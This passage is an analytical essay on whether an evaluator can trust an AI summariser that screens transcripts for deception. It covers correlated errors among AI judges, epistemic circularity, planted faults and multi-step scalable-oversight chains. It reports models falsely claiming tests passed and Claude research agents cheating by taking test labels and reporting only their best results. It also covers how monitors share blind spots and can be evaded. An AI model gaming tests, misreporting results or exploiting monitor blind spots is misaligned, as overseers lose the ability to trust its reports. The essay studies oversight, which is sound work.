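Psychologists call this kind of self-monitoring metacognition. In experiments in the 1960s, Patrick Rabbitt found that people who pressed the wrong key in a fast task often corrected themselves almost at once, without anyone telling them. People can also improve on their own estimates. Nash (2017), in *Sequential sampling magnitude estimation and the wisdom of crowds*, notes that the average of many judgments by one person is often remarkably accurate, and credits the finding to Edward Vul and Harold Pashler. In their study,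 averaging in a person's own second guess helped about a tenth as much as averaging in another person's guess if the second guess was made straight away, and about a third as much if it was made three weeks later. Participants used the same brain for both guesses, but after three weeks they had probably forgotten some of what led them to the first.

Adding the numbers again catches a slip because the same slip is unlikely to happen twice. It would not help someone who had always believed that seven eights are 54, since she would get the same wrong answer each time and become more confident in it. The philosopher Joëlle Proust argues that much of metacognition relies on feelings, such as ease or doubt, rather than on thoughts about one's own thoughts. A settled misconception may produce no feeling of doubt. The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues also found that people notice biases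 more readily in others than in themselves.

All this applies to the summariser if it is part of the evaluator. Running it again on the transcript ranked 3,000th might correct a random slip, but if the summariser consistently treats false reports of success as routine, it will give the same answer. Opening the transcript is a better check because her own reading does not depend on the summariser's bias. Like Inga with her doubtful memory, she can find an error in a part of herself, as long as she checks it against something that does not share the error.

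### Separate judges with the same blind spot

Philosophers of science have a related debate about when several kinds of evidence support a conclusion better than one. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon (2017) distinguish probabilistic independence from ontic independence, where the lines of evidence depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. Ontic independence is close to sharing no parts, and they argue that it is not enough to provide this added support.

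One of their cases shows how hard it is to tell whether evidence is independent in either sense. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw a new structure inside bacteria, which they named the mesosome. They used several preservation methods and both light and electron microscopes, so the evidence seemed varied. Most scientists now think mesosomes were an artifact, partly because of results from newer preservation methods.

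Even two separate sources can support a conclusion less together than either does alone. For example, two unrelated summarisers might both describe a run as "entirely routine and exemplary". Either report alone would be reassuring, but the same odd phrase in both might mean that the transcript contains a hidden instruction telling AI readers to use it, which would be alarming.

Stegenga and Menon also show that some sharing is harmless. They doubt that two lines of evidence ever rest on entirely different background theories, and they don't object to sharing an extremely well-established assumption, such as wave optics in microscopy. The evaluator and the summariser both use ordinary arithmetic to count failed tests, but that doesn't make the evaluator less independent. A shared assumption is a problem when there is a real chance that it is false.

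Two separate people can still amount to one source of evidence. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a follower's agreement adds no evidence, because he would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong.

An evaluator who accepts every summary is a follower in this sense, even if the summariser is outside her mind. If she is slightly more critical, her agreement is still weak evidence. Suppose she accepts 99 per cent of the correct labels and 90 per cent of the incorrect ones. Her agreement multiplies the odds that a label is correct by only 1.1 (0.99 divided by 0.90), while her disagreement multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 10. The testing body learns much more from each of the few labels she rejects than from each one she accepts, which is a reason to protect her ability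 to dissent.

Schupbach argues in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that the usual accounts based on probabilistic independence fail to capture the right kind of variety in evidence. He sketches an alternative based on Paul Horwich's idea that varied evidence eliminates rival hypotheses. On this approach, the evaluator should ask what else could explain a "routine" label, such as the summariser failing to recognise false reports of success. Reading the transcript could rule this out, while a second summariser with the same weakness could not. Evidential independence gives her the same practical advice, and neither approach requires her to ask whether the two checks share a part.

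### What a clean report is worth

The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose the evaluator and the summariser each judge the same 1,000 runs of a difficult job, and 200 of them contain a fault. The evaluator misses 30 per cent of faults and the summariser misses 20 per cent. Neither raises false alarms. A run gets a clean report when both pass it.

If the summariser and the evaluator miss faults independently, both miss the same 6 per cent of the faults (30 per cent of 20 per cent), or 12 runs. Adding the 800 sound runs gives 812 clean reports, so the chance that a run with a clean report has a fault is 12 in 812, or 1.5 per cent. If the evaluator instead misses every fault that the summariser misses, both miss the same 20 per cent of the faults, or 40 runs. There are then 840 clean reports, and the chance of a fault is 4.8 per cent, more than three times as high.

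In general, let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses among faulty runs. The probability *q* that both miss a given fault is

*q* = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

If *p* is the prior probability of a fault, the probability of a fault after a clean report is

*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*).

The correlation is zero if the misses are unrelated, and positive if the evaluator and the summariser tend to miss the same faults. It cannot rise above 0.76 in this example, because the evaluator misses some faults that the summariser catches.

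| How the misses are related | ρ | Both miss | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| She catches every fault the summariser misses | −0.33 | 0% | 0% |
| Unrelated | 0 | 6% | 1.5% |
| Moderately correlated | 0.39 | 13.1% | 3.2% |
| Strongly correlated | 0.56 | 16.3% | 3.9% |
| She misses every fault the summariser misses | 0.76 | 20% | 4.8% |

The last figure is also the chance of a fault if the testing body relies on the summariser alone. The evaluator's approval therefore makes a clean report no safer in the last case, even though she catches 70 per cent of faults. The first row shows that independent errors are not the best case. An evaluator who is good at catching the faults the summariser misses is more useful than one whose errors are independent of the summariser's, even if both catch the same number.

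The formulas are the same whether the summariser is part of the evaluator's mind or an adviser to her. In the first case she is a single overseer with two ways of noticing a fault, and in the second there are two parties who can each notice it. Either way, both fail together in 6 or 20 per cent of faulty runs, and the chance of a fault after a clean report is 1.5 or 4.8 per cent.

How the overseer thinks of the summariser can still affect how strongly her misses correlate with its misses, by changing what she does. If she regards it as part of herself and stops reading transcripts, the correlation will rise. But it rises because she stopped reading, and it would also rise if she stopped because she trusted the summariser as an expert.

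### How often AI models make the same mistakes

A testing body might choose a summariser from another developer to avoid shared errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes. Simple agreement is a poor measure of this, since two models that each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly must agree on most of them. Their measure therefore compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. It also counts two wrong answers as agreement only to the extent that the models favour the same wrong option.

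Goel and colleagues used the measure to study nine models as judges of 39 others. Without seeing the solutions, the judges decided whether written answers to 8,707 difficult questions were correct. Models more similar to the judge received higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a clear link remained after they adjusted for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right only 41 per cent of the time and the Llama model 51 per cent. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites a later audit by Kuai and colleagues that also linked a judge's dependence on a model to excessive approval of its output.

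Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Their data came from multiple-choice tests, and they do not claim to have shown the cause of the similarity. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. They found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. They also found highly correlated errors among the larger and more accurate models, even when the developers and designs differed.

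If *k* equally accurate AI judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. By this formula, even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be worth fewer than three. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. But "wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, who were themselves divided on some items.

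Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all the leading models in the study, those from different companies shared errors about as much as those from the same company.

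An older or weaker model may be a more independent judge. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from about 1.9 to 3.8. However, the three strongest models alone still gave more accurate majority verdicts (93.3 per cent) than the mixed panel of eleven (91.5 per cent). A testing body should therefore consider a second judge's accuracy as well as its independence, because a poor enough judge's mistakes may outweigh the benefit of their being different.

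Differences in how models are built may also help. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that RoBERTa, an older type of language model, shared fewer errors with current models than those models shared with one another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for such differences in the text itself by compressing answers from pairs of models to measure how many patterns they shared, after allowing for character frequency. Among 38 models, the pairs that shared the fewest patterns had about half as much shared failure, beyond chance, as the pairs that shared the most. Differences in meaning alone predicted almost nothing. A testing body could use this method to choose a summariser before it had any examples of shared mistakes, though the association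 was modest.

These figures do not all measure the same thing, and some of the shared errors may come from the questions. In *FinGREAT* (2026), which tests how well models classify passages from financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra each misclassified 35 of 483 passages, and 27 of these were the same. If their errors were unrelated, they would have shared only two or three. But the 27 may include ambiguous passages that a careful person would also get wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge were wrong in the same places, but could not establish whether shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters caused this.

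By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model, although several other models in the study were strongly correlated. The study used 62 questions, so the true correlation for that pair could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.36. These results don't justify assuming either that any two leading models share most of their blind spots or that models from different companies have different ones.

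The worked example depends on the correlation between a person and a tool, which these studies of AI judges do not measure. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, offers some indirect evidence from forecasting. The errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 yes-or-no questions. A high correlation does not necessarily mean that the models shared mistaken beliefs, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters had erred on much the same topics as the models, perhaps because the models learned from human writing. This comparison is weak evidence because it covered only five topics, but if it is right, an evaluator who had never used AI could still share some of the summariser's blind spots.

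Shared mistakes also matter more for some kinds of false report than for others. If the model under test misread the output of a failed backup test and reported a success, a similar summariser might misread it too. If the model read the output correctly and reported a success anyway, we can infer less from the benchmark results about what the summariser would do. It might notice that the report contradicts the output, or it might have learned from similar training to treat such reports as acceptable.

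### No one should judge their own case

Step 5 is more plausible if it applies only to the part that does the judging. Roman law had a maxim that no one should be judge in their own case, and courts still use it. In 2016, the US Supreme Court held that the chief justice of Pennsylvania should not have helped decide the case of a prisoner whose death sentence he had sought as a prosecutor. According to the Federalist Society's *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, the Court was concerned that he might be "psychologically wedded" to his earlier position. The prisoner won relief even though the chief justice's vote had not been decisive, partly because nobody could determine how far he had influenced his colleagues.

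A summariser with the same weights as the model under test raises a similar concern. Suppose training has taught the model that reporting a failed test as a success is an acceptable way to finish a job. The summariser would then judge the false report with the same disposition that produced it. The evaluator cannot expect the summariser to flag the report as deceptive, however many times she runs it.

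Step 5 could therefore be the claim that independent oversight requires the overseer and the overseen system to share no part that determines the answer to the overseer's question. Running the model and the summariser on the same chips does not break this rule, because the chips do not determine what counts as deception. A shared filter that blocks instructions for making weapons would not matter when the evaluator is looking for deception, but it would if she had to judge whether the filter works. Shared weights matter if she lets the summariser decide which runs are deceptive, but much less if she uses it only to find every line that mentions a test and then judges those lines herself.

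The legal rule has exceptions too. Vermeule's *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* calls it a "misleading half-truth", because public law often lets officials and institutions judge the extent of their own powers. Vermeule also discusses conflicts between impartiality and expertise, and cases about judges' salaries, in which every available judge has an interest. The rule of necessity allows judges to hear such cases because otherwise nobody could. Trial judges also routinely reconsider their own rulings when a lawyer points out a mistake. This is a sensible way to correct errors, but it would be a poor way to find out whether the judge was corrupt.

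A testing body might also face a case of necessity. If only the model under test could read such long transcripts, using a copy of it might be better than reading 60 at random. The body would then have to compensate, for instance by having people read a larger sample of the runs the copy passed.

A defender of the original step 5 could still say that a strict rule is safer, because anyone can check whether two models have the same weights, while shared errors are hard to measure. This is a good argument for a precaution. If 1 run in 100 is deceptive, 300 transcripts classified by people will contain about three deceptive ones, far too few to estimate whether the evaluator and the summariser miss the same kind. The testing body could plant more examples, but only of the kinds of deception it has thought of. Until it has better evidence, it could reasonably refuse any summariser with the same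 weights as the model under test. But this makes separateness a sign of independence rather than part of what independence means, and the measurements from rival companies' models show that the sign is unreliable.

The testing body also does not need to accept the extended mind thesis to forbid the evaluator from using a copy of the model under test. The copy would be just as unsuitable if it were an outside adviser rather than part of the evaluator's mind, because its judgment would still come from the weights that produced the behaviour.

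## Whether an overseer can establish a tool's reliability while relying on it

A summariser from an unrelated developer can still be a poor one, so the evaluator needs some reason to think hers is accurate. Such a reason becomes harder to find the longer she uses it, because more of what she knows about the transcripts comes from the summariser. Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) examines the general problem that people often rely on a source to conclude that the same source is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* illustrates it with the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid's remark that it would be ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, since he would say yes either way.

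*Extended circularity* (Carter and Kallestrup, 2018) argues that this problem threatens the claim that people can gain knowledge through tools that are part of their thinking.

### A thermometer in the head

Carter and Kallestrup start from a story by the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A man called TrueTemp has a device in his head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it. He doesn't know the device is there and just finds himself thinking, correctly, that it is 28 degrees. Many philosophers deny that he knows the temperature. Carter and Kallestrup explain this by saying that he deserves no credit for being right, because he merely repeats the device's output.

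Yet TrueTemp meets the trust-and-glue conditions. The device is always on, he can use its readings whenever he needs them, and he accepts them without question. If those conditions were enough, Otto would be no better off than TrueTemp, and defenders of the extended mind want to say that Otto knows where the museum is, just as Inga does. Carter and Kallestrup therefore look for something that Otto could have and TrueTemp lacks. They add four requirements, each in response to a case:

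- The person must endorse the tool as reliable, as well as accepting its output. TrueTemp has never thought about his device, so he fails.
- The endorsement must come from a reliable source. If TrueTemp believed in his device because of a message in a fortune cookie, he would know no more about the temperature than before.
- The endorsement must not come from the tool. If a book about Rome contains a sentence saying that everything in the book is reliable, that sentence gives the reader no further reason to believe the rest.
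- The endorsement must be rational in the light of the person's other beliefs. Suppose a trustworthy person tells TrueTemp about his device. He has never heard of anyone with such an ability, so he ought to be suspicious, and simply believing the story would be unreasonable.

One might object that we don't require this much of ordinary memory. Inga has never checked hers, and small children know things without having a view on whether their memories are reliable. Carter and Kallestrup suggest that stricter conditions could apply to outside tools than to natural abilities, or that the requirement could lapse when a tool replaces an ability people normally have from birth. The second suggestion might exempt Otto's notebook, but it wouldn't exempt the summariser, because reading 6,000 transcripts overnight isn't an ability people are born with.

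These requirements make step 1 of the overlap argument harder to satisfy. If they are right, trust and easy access are not enough to make the summariser part of the evaluator's thinking. She also needs good, independent grounds for believing it is reliable. Without them she is in the same position as TrueTemp, and establishing them is already much of what we want an overseer to do.

### Why Otto cannot check his notebook

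Otto has two ways to endorse his notebook, and Carter and Kallestrup argue that neither works. He could rely on his memory, but that is failing and so isn't a reliable source. Or he could rely on the notebook, which would be circular.

He might hope to escape by building up a track record:

1. On Monday he writes down something true, such as the museum's address.
2. On Tuesday he reads the entry and accepts it.
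3. He concludes that the notebook has preserved a true belief.
4. He does the same with many other entries.
5. He concludes that the notebook is reliable.

The reasoning becomes circular at step 3. Otto can't remember what he believed on Monday, so he can't know that Tuesday's entry matches what he wrote then. He is assuming that the notebook preserved it. If someone had changed 53rd Street to 51st overnight, he would have counted the altered entry as another success.

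The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gives a similar example without the memory loss. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, although she has no evidence that it is accurate. Each time she looks at it, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and, relying only on the gauge, that the tank is full. After many such notes, she concludes from her perfect record that the gauge is reliable, but a stuck gauge would have given her an equally perfect record. An evaluator does the same if she reads "routine" beside a run, believes it, and counts it as one more correct label.

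### Whether the circle matters

Otto could ask a friend with an excellent memory to test the notebook and tell him the result. Her report would be reliable and independent of the notebook. Carter and Kallestrup accept this, but point out that he would soon forget what she said unless he wrote it in the notebook, and would then be relying on the notebook again. They also doubt that someone with his memory could revise his other beliefs enough to make the endorsement rational. The evaluator has neither problem. She can remember a test report and keep a copy where the summariser can't access it. Carter and Kallestrup say that the same requirements apply to people with good memories, who have more ways to meet them.

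The NDPR reviewer objects more generally that circularity troubles most theories of knowledge, so it may not be a special problem for the extended mind. Alston argued that nobody can show that perception, memory or reasoning is reliable without relying on it at some point. If people must know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it, they need a second source to establish this, then a third to establish that the second is reliable, until they run out of sources. Without that requirement, it is hard to explain why Roxanne has not learned that her gauge works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no completely satisfactory solution exists.

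This excuses relying on eyesight more than it excuses relying on a summariser. People have nothing to replace their senses with, but the evaluator can read a transcript herself, and when it is too long to read, she can decline to recommend release. Alston defended our basic ways of forming beliefs on the ground that we have no practical alternative to them, but a testing body usually has one.

Michael Bergmann offers a different defence. He thinks circular reasoning is harmful only in what he calls questioned contexts, where someone uses it to settle a doubt about the source. A person who doubts the notebook must also doubt every premise she takes from it, so the argument cannot help her. Where nobody doubts the source, the same reasoning may be harmless. *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006) describes his position as relying on people not doubting their own faculties. Carter and Kallestrup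 reply that the argument fails even for someone with no opinion on whether the source is reliable, because she has no right to its premises until she accepts its conclusion. Roxanne's case supports them, since nobody in it doubts the gauge.

An overseer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because she works in a questioned context. Her job exists because people won't take the model's good conduct for granted. If she recommends against release, the company may ask why she believes the summariser, and if she recommends release, an injured customer may later ask the same thing. She couldn't convince either of them by citing the summariser's own verdicts.

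Using a doubtful source to examine itself is still sometimes reasonable. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) argues, with qualifications, that nothing is especially wrong with using a questionable source to judge its own reliability. If so, an evaluator who isn't justified in trusting the summariser about itself may not be justified in trusting it about the other 5,940 runs either. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* adds that a critical listener can learn something about a witness from a rich body of the witness's testimony. The evaluator could compare the summariser's descriptions of the same runs under differently worded instructions, but like rerunning it, this would reveal only random slips.

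### Tests with known answers

Roxanne could check her fuel gauge at a petrol station by filling the tank and comparing the litres on the pump with the change on the gauge. Similarly, an evaluator can use a blind test to calibrate the summariser on runs that people have already classified. This avoids circular reasoning as long as the labels don't come from the summariser. The testing body can also plant faults by instructing a model to deceive in a particular way and recording where it did so. The testing body then knows what the summariser should report before anybody reads the run.

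Suppose the summariser finds all 60 planted faults. A tool that misses 5 per cent of such faults would find all 60 less than one time in 20. The evaluator therefore has fairly strong evidence that the summariser's true miss rate is below 5 per cent for faults of that kind, and she didn't have to trust the summariser to get it.

The circularity can return if the tool gets access to the test answers. The AI developer Anthropic found that its Claude models, working as automated researchers, could cheat by taking test labels from a remote server and by reporting only their best results. It then had one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, help people oversee closely related models by monitoring about 1,600 transcripts of the research agents for cheating. How far people can trust a clean result from such a monitor depends on how well it detects cheating that they have confirmed in some other way.

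A less obvious leak occurs when a developer improves a summariser using scores from an AI judge and the testing body then marks the summariser's test with the same judge. A high mark may then show only that the summariser has learned to produce what that judge scores highly. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes this problem in the evaluation of search systems and warns that it can arise by accident, through shared training data or methods. It recommends comparing the AI judge's rankings with those from human assessors. These assessors should not have learned to read transcripts from the summariser's descriptions, because they may have learned its mistakes, as people did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces.

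### Runs that nobody can check unaided

Some of the model's jobs may last for weeks. A transcript of 4 million words would take about 267 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and by the end the reader would have forgotten most of the beginning. For these jobs the evaluator is in Otto's position, because she can't confirm the summariser's labels with her unaided judgment and her only other source is the summariser.

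She could argue that the summariser did well on the short runs. That is some evidence, but the long runs differ in ways that are likely to matter, and they may also hold most of the danger. Suppose 54 of 5,400 short runs are deceptive, compared with 60 of 600 long runs, because a longer job gives a model more chances to hide a failure. If the summariser misses 2 per cent of the deceptive short runs and 40 per cent of the deceptive long ones, it misses about 25 in total, only one of them short. A blind test on short runs would therefore produce excellent results but give her almost no evidence about the 24 long runs it misses.

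She can narrow the gap by testing runs of increasing length. If the miss rate stays at 2 per cent from 10,000 words up to 300,000, she has better reason to expect a similar rate at 4 million than if it doubles at each stage. Planted faults help more, because whoever planted them knows where they are, even in a transcript nobody could read. But they cover only known kinds of deception. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit. Anthropic's automated researchers worked on ten failures that benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and the results may not carry over to research that people find hard to supervise.

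The evaluator may also be able to check an answer she could not have found herself. If the summariser flags a false report and quotes the two passages that contradict each other, she can confirm it in minutes. If it only labels a report "routine", she has no such passages to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person should accept a model's claim only on the strength of checks it has passed, each with a known limit on how often it would pass a false claim. If ten independent checks would each pass a false claim at most half the time, the claim would pass all ten less than once in a thousand times. But the limit depends on the claim. If the summariser claims that all 400 progress reports from a long run are true when one is false, checking ten at random would miss the false one 97.5 per cent of the time.

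A second tool is useful if it directs the evaluator's attention to something she can check. In the experiments that *Interactive Proof* reviews, judges were more accurate when two AI advisers argued for opposite answers than when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In the experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. An opposing adviser has a reason to point out that evidence. The evaluator could therefore have a second model argue that a supposedly routine run was deceptive, citing passages for her to check.

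If the second tool only agrees with the first, she has less evidence. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that a system reasons in a circle when it treats another language model's opinion as an observation, and that using a stronger model doesn't solve this. This is a fair warning against treating a second opinion as fact, but it would go too far to say that the opinion can never be evidence, because a blind test may show that the second tool finds faults the summariser misses. The value of its agreement then depends on how correlated the two tools' errors are.

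An outside evaluator can do for the testing body what the friend did for Otto, and can use planted runs that neither the company nor the first evaluator has seen. But if she reaches her verdict with the same summariser, her report is not independent evidence of its reliability. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that help to improve themselves, lists dependent review evidence among the things that can undermine oversight, and calls for independent review. Where the task exceeds everyone's unaided ability, the outside evaluator can add different tools and planted cases, but like the first evaluator, she cannot read the transcript herself.

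### An overseer that includes the system in training

AI researchers met this limit when they wanted to train models on tasks too hard for a person to judge, such as comparing two designs for a city's transport system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method called iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones, giving these to several copies of the current model and combining their answers. In the transport example, one copy might estimate costs and another how well each design serves different groups, while the person decides how much each consideration matters. The developers then train the model to give the combined answer by itself. Copies of the improved model help the person answer slightly harder questions, and the process repeats.

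The person and copies of the model they are training together supply the training answers, so the overseer includes the overseen system by design. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version even closer to the overlap argument, in which the person uses the model to inspect that same model as training changes it. Both designs include the overlap because the person could not judge the hard answers alone.

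Trust is supposed to pass from each version of *X* to the next. At first *X* answers at random, so any good answers are the person's own, and *X* learns to copy the simple ones. If she can rely on *X* for simple questions, she can combine its answers into reliable answers to harder questions, and the next version learns from those. Nobody has to assume that the final version is trustworthy to train it. This is better than Otto's position because the help at each stage comes from a version that has already learned to answer the easier questions from an overseer people had reason to trust.

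But the argument holds only if every stage works. One of Christiano and colleagues' test tasks shows how small errors could build up. A rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the task is to find where an item ends up after the rule is applied many times. To apply it 32 times, the overseer asks for 16 applications and then for 16 more from that point. Suppose *X* is right about two applications 99 per cent of the time, and later versions add no mistakes of their own. An answer for 32 applications then depends on 16 two-application answers, and all 16 are right only about 85 per cent of the time.

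In the experiments, the loss was slight at each level, and the method solved five such tasks while being at worst modestly slower than training on the correct answers. As a safeguard, the overseer returned a question mark when the answers it received were inconsistent or inconclusive. However, the researchers replaced the person with a hand-written program that always knew how to divide the question. They say the results don't show whether people can break real tasks down in this way.

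A consistent mistake would be harder to stop than a random one. Suppose the testing body trained its own summariser by this method, and the person's handbook wrongly listed half-true progress reports as routine. The first version would learn this mistake from her. She would then use that version to judge longer passages, and train the next version on those judgments. Every version would treat such reports the same way, so a consistency check would find nothing. By the time the summariser was reading 4 million words, nobody would have looked at the original passages for many versions.

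Later proposals also build oversight in steps. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes recursive reward modelling, in which models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and successively more capable ones help train more powerful systems. Wen (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, explores having the overseer judge a critique of an answer, or a critique of that critique, when the answer is too hard to judge directly. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well". People would have to establish that trust somehow before they relied on the model to check its successors.

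### What recent work has found about such chains

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often a chain would succeed. In their chains, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to evade the other's oversight, and rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which a player 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in 11. From the results they estimated the chance that the best possible chain would succeed when the final system was 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer:

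| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side of an argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

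More steps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Which effect wins depends on whether overseeing is easier than evading for two models of equal ability. The following figures use Engels and colleagues' formula for a final system that is 600 points stronger than the first overseer, assuming that both skills improve equally with general ability:

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
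|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 300 points | 15% | 25% | 26% | 19% |
| 600 points | 50% | 72% | 75% | 72% |

A chain therefore helps most when the overseer already has the easier job, and it makes oversight worse without that advantage. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and multiplied the results. They note that errors at different steps may depend on each other, which could make a real chain better or worse than they calculated. The models also tried to deceive only because they were instructed to.

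An error that gets into a chain may stay there. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave fairly small models a trait, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and trained each new generation on the previous one's output. The traits usually faded or stayed the same, and with enough data one of them lasted for at least 20 generations. They seldom grew stronger, doing so in only 12 of 270 trials when the models learned from free-form documents. Some traits did reliably strengthen when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers, but this mostly stopped when they restarted each generation from the original model.

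Roe and colleagues find these results reassuring because harmful traits seldom grow by accident. The results are less reassuring for an overseer, because a blind spot can cause harm without growing. If it persists, the twentieth summariser will miss the same false reports as the first. However, the experiment didn't include an overseer trying to remove the trait, and a habit of flattery may not spread in the same way as a mistaken view of what counts as deception.

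Inspecting the training data might not reveal the problem either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an effect called subliminal learning. Researchers instruct one model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers can acquire the love of cats. This happens most consistently when both come from the same original model, as successive versions in a chain often would. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. If that is right, developers may be able to avoid the effect by training each generation differently.

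Repetition can also correct some errors. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model trained repeatedly on its own judgments of its answers can overcome a poor start that a single round of training probably could not. This counts against the idea that every chain must degrade. But because the training relies on the model's own judgments, the result offers little reassurance to an evaluator who doubts the standard the model uses to judge.

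*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how a chain of AI agents could fail even if none of them tried to cause harm. One agent helps researchers make the next one safe, and the work convinces both the researchers and the agent but contains a systematic error that neither can see, so they go ahead with false confidence. For this reason, Anthropic considered it comparatively safe to automate work on failures that have objective benchmarks, where success does not depend on fallible human judgment.

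A testing body can apply the same idea to a series of summarisers by keeping a set of planted runs that no summariser has seen and testing every new version on them directly, instead of relying on the previous version's approval. If the twentieth summariser misses a planted false report, the testing body will find out, no matter how many earlier versions approved that summariser. The survey of self-improving systems similarly recommends matched comparisons to find out whether oversight still works after developers change how a system improves itself.

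The planted runs can't do this for a kind of deception that nobody has thought to plant. The evaluator may have only the summariser's output as evidence that the 600 long runs contain no such deception. She could then recommend release only for jobs short enough for people to check.
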